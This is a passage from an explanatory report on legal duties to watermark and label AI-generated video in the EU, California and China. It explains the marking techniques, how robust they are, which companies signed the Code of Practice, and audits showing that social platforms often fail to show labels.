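| A company runs the model and sells access to an app | The app company | Its professional customers, but not its private ones |
| A film studio installs the weights for its own productions | The studio, as provider of an in-house system | The studio, as deployer |
| A developer publishes the weights inside a complete, usable program | The developer, even if the licence is open-source | Professional users of the program |
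| A developer publishes bare weights, and someone runs them at home for private purposes | Probably nobody | Nobody |

It could be argued that the home user in the last row is a provider because he assembled a system for his own use, but that argument is as doubtful here as under the nudification ban. Someone who writes a free interface that can load any model could argue that it is only a component, and the guidelines exempt open-source components that are not themselves AI systems.

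A foreign provider does not fall under these duties solely because its system's output is used incidentally or unforeseeably in the EU. But a foreign deployer who posts a deepfake on the open internet can be covered, because the Commission treats the deployer as foreseeing an EU audience.

### How marking works

A provider can attach information to a generated video in several ways.

**Signed metadata** is a record stored in the file alongside the picture and sound. When the system finishes a clip, it records that the clip is AI-generated, and perhaps the system's name and the time. It then uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from this information. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since, which makes the record difficult to forge. Copying the file unchanged preserves the record, but it is easily lost, because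 a screen recording creates a new file without it and some platforms drop it when they convert an upload.

An **invisible watermark** is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice but a detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the video itself, it remains when the metadata is gone. Providers design watermarks to survive compression, cropping, resizing and similar changes, but heavy alteration can still destroy them. An attacker may also try to copy a watermark onto genuine footage to make a real event look fake.

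With **fingerprinting**, the provider calculates a compact description of each clip it generates and stores it in a database, without adding anything to the file. When somebody later submits a video, the provider calculates its description and looks for a close match. This can work even after someone has removed the other marks, but only if the provider stored the clip's description. Clips generated by a model running on a private computer are not recorded in any such database.

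**Detectors** read these signals and report the result. Forensic detectors instead look for traces that generation leaves in a video, so they need no mark. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), makes forensic detection optional on the grounds that it is not mature enough to meet the legal standard.

A mark identifies the system that made a clip, not the person who ordered it. The Commission's guidelines advise against processing information about the creator for marking, to comply with data protection law. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, by contrast, want traceability that would connect a sexual deepfake to its maker. A mark can lead investigators to the right service, but they would still need its account records to find the user.

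### Why the place of the watermark matters

A provider can add a watermark while the model is generating a clip or after the clip is finished. Either method works on a hosted service, because the customer receives the finished file but has no access to the software that made it.

How a watermark is added matters when a model's weights are open. If a separate program adds it at the end, anyone who runs the model with other software gets unmarked clips, perhaps without knowing that a watermark was intended. A mark introduced during generation can have the same weakness if the code that runs the model adds it. The most durable approach is to train the model so that its weights produce the pattern, which gives ordinary users marked clips by default. Fine-tuning may still weaken this mark, as it does other built-in safeguards.

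Signed metadata has a related problem. A company can keep its signing key secret on its own servers, but a program that signs clips on a user's computer must either carry a key that the user might extract or lack a trusted key. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this and excuse signatories from keeping keys confidential where local use makes that impossible.

### How robust the marks are

The Code sets no maximum error rate, but it requires marking and detection together to withstand recompression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, changes of speed and filming from a screen. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, including removing a mark, copying it onto other content and regenerating the clip. Recognised benchmarks do not yet exist, so each company tests its own system using internal benchmarks and industry practice. It must give the results to a regulator on request, but the Code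 does not require it to publish them, so outsiders cannot readily compare one company's watermark with another's.

The Code calls for two layers, metadata and a watermark, because its drafters found that no single technique meets all four legal requirements for video. In a hypothetical case, if 60 per cent of clips lose their metadata when shared and the watermark detector misses 5 per cent of clips after ordinary compression, adding the watermark cuts the share of clips with no working mark from 60 to 3 per cent, provided that the two failures are unrelated. This calculation does not hold if someone deliberately attacks both marks.

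False alarms matter as much as missed clips. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, of which 50,000 carry a watermark. A detector that finds 95 per cent of these correctly flags 47,500. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 950,000, it flags 9,500 unmarked videos, so one flag in six is wrong. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, there would be about ten wrong flags. A detector with a seemingly low false-alarm rate may therefore be unfit for labelling videos automatically, and a Code with no numerical limit leaves regulators to decide what error rate is acceptable.

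Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, asks who is liable when someone strips a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads it. The provider can say it met the standard, because Article 50 requires only what is technically feasible. The person who removed the mark may be a private individual with no duty under the Act, although other laws may apply. The platform may have to act under the Digital Services Act, but its software would have no mark left to read.

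### The commitments in the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code with input from companies, academics and campaign groups. Section 1 covers providers' marking duty, and Section 2 covers deployers' labelling duty. An organisation can sign either section or both, but it must accept all the commitments in any section it signs.

| Commitment | Section 1: providers | Section 2: deployers |
|---|---|---|
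| 1 | Mark outputs, normally with signed metadata and a watermark | Label deepfakes and certain texts with an "AI" icon or an equivalent |
| 2 | Offer a detector with understandable results | Set up internal procedures and train staff |
| 3 | Meet the four quality requirements | Disclose deepfakes in artistic and similar works without spoiling them |
| 4 | Test, document and cooperate with authorities | Keep human review and editorial responsibility for texts published without a label |

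The detector must be free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if running the service is expensive. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers never pay. The provider must normally delete a submitted video as soon as the check is finished. This matters to a woman who wants to check an intimate clip of herself without another company keeping a copy.

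A person who finds a suspicious video does not know which company's detector to try, so signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a common method of sending queries, a readable pointer in the file to the right detector, a shared detection service or something comparable. Some companies already share technology. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners in work on transparency tools such as its SynthID watermark.

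Signatories must try to preserve metadata on files that customers upload to their systems and must forbid customers to tamper with it. A developer that releases its model under an open-source licence need only warn users against tampering in its documentation. Signatories also promise not to offer tools meant to defeat the marks. The Code encourages but does not require social platforms to keep metadata on the videos they show, so the commitments largely do not cover the most common cause of accidental metadata loss.

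Deployers who sign Section 2 must make the label visible without requiring a click and keep it on screen long enough for people to notice it. For audio-only content, a short spoken notice at the beginning replaces the icon. The Code encourages but does not require deployers to explain what AI changed, for example that only a face is artificial.

Earlier drafts were stricter on model developers. The first, from December 2025, would have imposed firm obligations on developers that signed. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reports that the second, from March 2026, eased them. The final text only encourages developers to build marks into their models and to supply detectors before release. Slaughter and May note that this matches Article 50, which applies to systems rather than models, but that the drafters' continued attention to models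 shows how central developers are. The drafters could not add a legal duty that the Act does not contain, though they could have kept the obligations as a condition of signing.

### Who signed

The Commission published an opinion on 8 July that the Code was adequate, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed on 9 July, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. Signatories can therefore use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and regulators will focus on whether they have kept their commitments. Following the Code may also reduce a fine, but it does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. Faegre Drinker stresses that signing is not a safe harbour.

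A company that does not sign the Code must show compliance in some other way. It may have to compare its measures with the Code's point by point, and it can expect more requests for information. This pressure is mild, but it could be costly for a small provider without a compliance department.

On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Section 1 had 103 signatories and Section 2 had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Synthesia signed Section 1. Black Forest Labs, which publishes the weights of its FLUX image models, signed both, so an open-weight developer can evidently accept the commitments. The signatories of Section 2 were more varied and included Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and many small agencies.

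The list did not include Alibaba, Tencent, Lightricks, MiniMax, ByteDance, Runway, Stability AI or xAI. None of them seems to have publicly refused, and companies can still join. Their absence is not a breach, and those that offer video services in the EU must mark their outputs anyway. But Alibaba and Tencent released the two models that Cui and colleagues' detector most often identified as the source of sexual deepfake videos. Their commitments would matter most, because a developer's voluntary commitment is almost the only way to get a mark into clips that people make by running the weights privately.

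### Duties on developers of general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. Many large text-to-video models probably exceed the threshold of 10²³ training operations, but outsiders cannot easily check because developers often do not publish how much computation they used. A model that only restores existing footage, such as SeedVR2, probably falls outside Article 53 because it does not generate video from text.

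A developer covered by Article 53 must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

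None of these duties requires a developer to filter out pornography, train a model to refuse requests or add a watermark. The documentation might help an app operator choose a model with a reliable mark, but an open-source developer may not have to supply it. The training summary could reveal that a developer collected material from pornographic sites, which would give researchers some of the evidence that Kamachee and colleagues could not find in technical reports.

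The Commission mentions marking as one way developers of models with systemic risk could reduce that risk. But the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold, and a much smaller model can be good at making intimate deepfakes.

The Commission published a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign and that Meta refused because it thought the Code restricted innovation. A year later Meta signed the code on marking, which is narrower and covers a technical task that Meta has its own reasons to do on its platforms.

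The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Alibaba published its last open Wan weights, version 2.2, in July 2025, so even if the model meets the definition, Alibaba does not yet have to publish a summary of its training data. Publishing the summary would not add a mark to the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

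## Labelling duties along the whole chain: California and China

California and China spread marking and labelling duties more widely than the EU, whose marking duty does not cover developers that release only model weights or the sites that host them. California's law extends to model-hosting sites and camera makers, and China's to app stores and private users.

### California's late start

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in the state and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for model-hosting sites, large platforms and camera makers.

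The law took effect on 2 August, but SB 1000 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) amended it on 30 September, with immediate effect. The amendment removed the user threshold, so the duties now apply to any company, however small, whose generator is publicly accessible in California. It also narrowed an exemption for media companies, which now covers only video games without user-generated content.

SB 1000 made one change in the opposite direction by ending producers' duty to offer customers the option of a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, who also wrote SB 942, argued that visible labels lead people to assume unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either assumption is true. His objection is fair while so much synthetic video carries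 no label. But the Act now depends entirely on platforms to inform viewers, and platforms' duties begin only in 2027.

### Who must do what in California

| Party | Main duty | Start | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer of a generative system | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; offer a free tool that reads it | 2 August 2026; smaller producers from 30 September | $5,000 per violation per day |
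| Licensee who has altered the system | After a notice, restore compliance or stop using the system, and report back | 30 September 2026 in this form | $5,000 per violation |
| Site that offers weights or source code for download | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the disclosure | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation |
| Platform with more than two million monthly users | Detect and show standard provenance data; not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day |
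| Maker of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed a hidden disclosure by default in devices first produced for sale in the state from the start date | 1 January 2028 | $5,000 per violation per day |

The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for these penalties, but victims and viewers cannot, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes. A producer that omits the disclosure for 30 days would owe $150,000 for one continuing violation. The statute does not list hosting sites or licensees among those penalised by the day, so a site might owe $5,000 for a model no matter how long the model stays up.

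**Producers.** The hidden disclosure must give the producer's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with recognised industry standards, all as far as technically feasible. Cropping, resizing and similar minor changes do not trigger the duty. The free tool has to recognise only the producer's own output, and the producer may instead send people to a suitable tool run by someone else.

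SB 1000 also forbids producers from requiring more personal information for access to their generators than is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Read literally, this could prevent a company from asking for identity documents, or even a telephone number, before it lets someone generate video. That would conflict with the proposal by Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, which relies on registered accounts to trace the makers of sexual deepfakes. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but the text contains no exception for preventing abuse.

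SB 942 required producers to include in their contracts a term obliging licensees to keep the system's ability to place the hidden disclosure. If a producer learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains how SB 1000 replaced revocation with a procedure of notices and reports.

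Suppose an app company licenses a video model and its engineers remove the watermarking step. Once the model's producer learns of this, it has 72 hours to end the company's authorisation or notify it of the breach. After a notice, the company has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to tell the producer which it did. If it does neither or sends no report, the producer must report the company to the attorney general. The procedure can take about a week. But producers have no duty to monitor their licensees, so a producer that does not check may never have to act.

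**Platforms and camera makers.** Platforms must tell users whether provenance data is available, which system or camera made the content and whether there is a digital signature. They must also let users inspect the data, but they need not look for signs of AI in files without it. The committee describes the legislature's plan as labelling synthetic content "fake" and a good share of genuine content "real", and the camera rule serves the second aim. A photograph with a camera's signature would be easier to trust, though for many years most genuine footage will come from older devices.

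Shortly after 2 August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies with more than a million monthly users. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images from the company's own generator. SB 1000 may have made compliance easier for the seven, since they can now point to another firm's tool, but it does not fix unreliable detectors.

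Other states have begun to copy parts of California's law. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026), Washington's similar requirements start on 1 February 2027, and Utah's law excuses services and platforms that adopt reasonable safeguards. The article also mentions that the Trump administration might challenge California's law.

### China's separate duties for providers, suppliers and users

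China's provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for using algorithms to generate or alter media, took effect on 10 January 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they regulate the services without banning the underlying techniques. They divide duties among three parties:

- *Service providers*, which offer the tools, must verify users' identities, check what users submit and what the system produces, and put a prominent label on content that could mislead the public, such as a face swap.
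- *Technical supporters*, which supply models or other technology to those services, share the duties to manage training data and review algorithms. A supporter whose tool edits faces or voices must also carry out a security assessment.
- *Users* must not make or spread prohibited content.

Nobody may remove, alter or hide a label. For tools that edit a person's face or voice, providers and supporters must prompt the user to inform that person and obtain separate consent. The provider does not have to hear from the person directly, so the rule is closer to a nudifier's consent checkbox than to Sora's identity check, although the provider does know who the user is.

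The EU's marking rules have no equivalent to the category of technical supporter. As a technical supporter, a company that trains a video model and supplies it to an app through an API has its own duties, even if it never deals with the app's customers, though the duty to label still lies mainly with the app.

Registration adds a check before launch. Under China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Regulators apply this broadly to public chatbots and generators. An app that calls an already registered model through an API follows a simpler local procedure and must display the model's name and registration number. AlgorithmWatch wanted similar disclosure in the EU's nudification ban, although an illegal nudifier will not register. The system also serves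 censorship, since the same rules require generated content to uphold official "core socialist values".

### How China's labelling measures work

China's *Measures for the Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, extend the labelling duty to platforms, app stores and people who post content. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) notes that the Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and that penalties come from other laws.

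The service that generates a video adds the first labels. A video that could mislead the public needs a visible label on its opening frame and near the player, and the file's metadata must record that the content is synthetic and which service produced it. The service may provide a copy without the visible label at a customer's request if it makes the customer responsible for labelling and keeps a record for at least six months.

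An app store must ask developers whether their app generates content and, if so, check their labelling materials before listing it. This gives the store a reason to refuse an app that has no labelling function.

A social platform checks each uploaded file in up to three steps:

1. If the metadata records that the content is synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it is.
2. If the metadata contains no such record but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it may be.
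3. If there is neither a record nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is synthetic.

The platform then adds its own name and an identifier to the metadata, so that the next platform can see where the file has been. Users who post synthetic content must declare it. The measures also forbid anyone to forge or remove labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

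The third step, forensic detection, is the most ambitious and the least reliable, so the EU's Code of Practice leaves it optional. A platform that fears the regulator may apply the "suspected" label freely and discredit genuine footage of a protest or an accident.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the rules partly through campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, including apps for undressing people in photographs, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and missing labels. In June it reported that the first phase had led to action against more than 3,500 AI products, the removal of about 960,000 items and penalties for about 3,700 accounts. These totals show that the regulator can reach many small apps quickly, without the long investigations seen in the Grok cases. They do not measure how much synthetic video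 remained or what share carried a label. The campaign also began before the labelling measures applied, so its results are not evidence that the measures work.

### When someone downloads the model

These rules all work best when a company runs the model on its own servers. The table below compares how they apply when someone downloads an open-weight video model, makes a deepfake at home and posts it on a large social platform.

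| Party | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the weights | No marking duty | Probably must build in a mark, if feasible | Data and security duties if it supports a service |
| Site that hosts the weights | No marking duty | From 2027, must not knowingly offer a model that places no mark | None by name |
| The man himself | None as a private person | None | Must declare the clip and keep its labels |
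| Social platform | Must reduce systemic risks; labelling is one listed option | From 2027, must show standard marks if there are any | Must look for marks, a declaration or traces |

California goes furthest at the model layer because its definitions are looser than the EU's. It defines a hosting platform as a site that offers a generative system's source code or model weights, which implies that weights alone can count as a system. A developer that publishes weights is therefore probably a producer, with a duty to make the model mark its output as far as feasible. Before SB 1000, the developer could have argued that a file has no monthly users to count, but that argument no longer matters.

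People who download the weights under an open licence are licensees, but the developer seldom knows who they are, and its duty to act covers only an "identifiable" licensee. Neither the old version of the duty nor the current one therefore affects an unidentified person using the model at home. The old version required the developer to revoke the licence, which would have been awkward for open-source licences because many cannot be withdrawn. The developer can now send a notice instead.

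The rule on hosting sites could matter more. If a video model's mark comes from a separate program, the weights alone add no disclosure, and from January a site that knows this may not offer them. Read strictly, the rule could remove many open video models and their fine-tuned variants from sites such as Hugging Face, at least for visitors in California. A developer could reply that the disclosure is not technically feasible, because nobody can yet build a mark into weights that fine-tuning will not damage. The word "knowingly" also protects a site that does not test its uploads. A prosecutor could remove that protection by sending the site evidence about a particular model, but the statute does not set a period after which the site is presumed to know, as AB 621 does for a nudifier's suppliers.

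China's rules depend less on the mark in the file. If the man strips the mark or the model never made one, he must still declare the clip, and the platform must still look for traces of generation. A man who makes deepfakes of a colleague is unlikely to declare them, so in practice labelling depends on the platform's detector. China's duties apply only to services for people in China, so Alibaba and Tencent can release weights that people elsewhere use without any of the Chinese labels.

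### Whether labels reach viewers

Four audits have tested what happens to marked files on social platforms. In each, the testers posted AI-generated material themselves, so they knew which posts should carry a label.

| Audit | Material | Platforms | Posts labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | Eight | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | AI images and videos, 516 posts | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169, or 33% |
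| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | The same five | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten generators | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 of 59, or 61% |

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether platforms would keep the provenance data in an AI-generated video. The reporters confirmed that their Sora clip carried Content Credentials, the industry's main standard for signed metadata, which a coalition called C2PA maintains. All eight platforms removed the data, although several of their owners belong to the coalition. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to open. OpenAI also left some videos unmarked, because its version of Sora for software developers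 added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark.

In its larger audit the same month, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and that TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent of images. A company that both generates and displays a clip cannot blame another firm for a lost mark, so these failures probably reflect low priority more than technical difficulty.

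By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. YouTube labelled about half of the posts and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains many of the missing labels. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains an older metadata field that can also record that an image is synthetic. Meta's generator used that field, whereas Google and OpenAI used Content Credentials. Instagram apparently read only the IPTC field and LinkedIn only Content Credentials. Pinterest read both, but not the newer form of Content Credentials that Google used. In these cases the generator marked the file and the platform checked for marks, but the viewer still saw no label. This can happen without either company breaking a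 promise, which is a good argument for a compulsory common format.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and most detailed test. On 21 September, the researchers used each of ten generators to make a realistic image or video of a person walking down a street, or both where the tool allowed it. They posted the files from empty accounts and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Instagram did far better than in the March audit, but the two audits used different tools, so the exact improvement is unknown.

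Luma was the only generator whose files had no machine-readable mark. In the results for individual files, platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads whose generators had marked them, or 65 per cent. YouTube did not label a marked clip from Grok, nor TikTok marked files from OpenAI. YouTube did label the Luma video, perhaps through its recently introduced internal detection system.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts to see which marks remained. Most of the original signals were gone, but those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can detect survived, and TikTok added its own signals to downloaded files. From 2027, California will require platforms to read provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. That best describes signed metadata, which is fragile, and platforms might not have to look for a company's own watermark. TechInformed describes one remedy, in which an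 invisible watermark points to a copy of the signed record stored elsewhere, so the record can be recovered after a platform strips the file. California's ban on knowingly stripping marks should also help, and TikTok's practice will make it harder for other platforms to argue that keeping them is infeasible.

Freshly generated files are the easiest to label. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts in late August with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake", and three of them classified a random 500 by hand. Only 33 per cent of the deepfakes they identified on sensitive subjects carried a label from the platform. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small, and the coders sometimes disagreed about what counted as a deepfake. Their definition also included computer graphics and game footage, which no AI company could have marked, so the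 labelling rate for AI video alone may be somewhat higher. Even so, the gap between 61 and 33 per cent suggests that many deepfakes reach platforms without a readable mark, either because someone edited or copied the file or because the generator never added one.

None of the four audits covers a platform inside China, so there is no comparable test of its three-step check. Meta has voluntarily moved towards part of the Chinese approach. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that on 2 December Instagram and Facebook began to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and said they would limit the reach of posts without them. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new viewers. Instagram's earlier rule had not covered images. Private individuals have no labelling duty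 under EU or Californian law, so Meta's rule may be the only one that applies to many people who post deepfakes on its platforms. However, Meta can enforce the rule only on content it detects, and it is most likely to miss clips that arrive without a mark.
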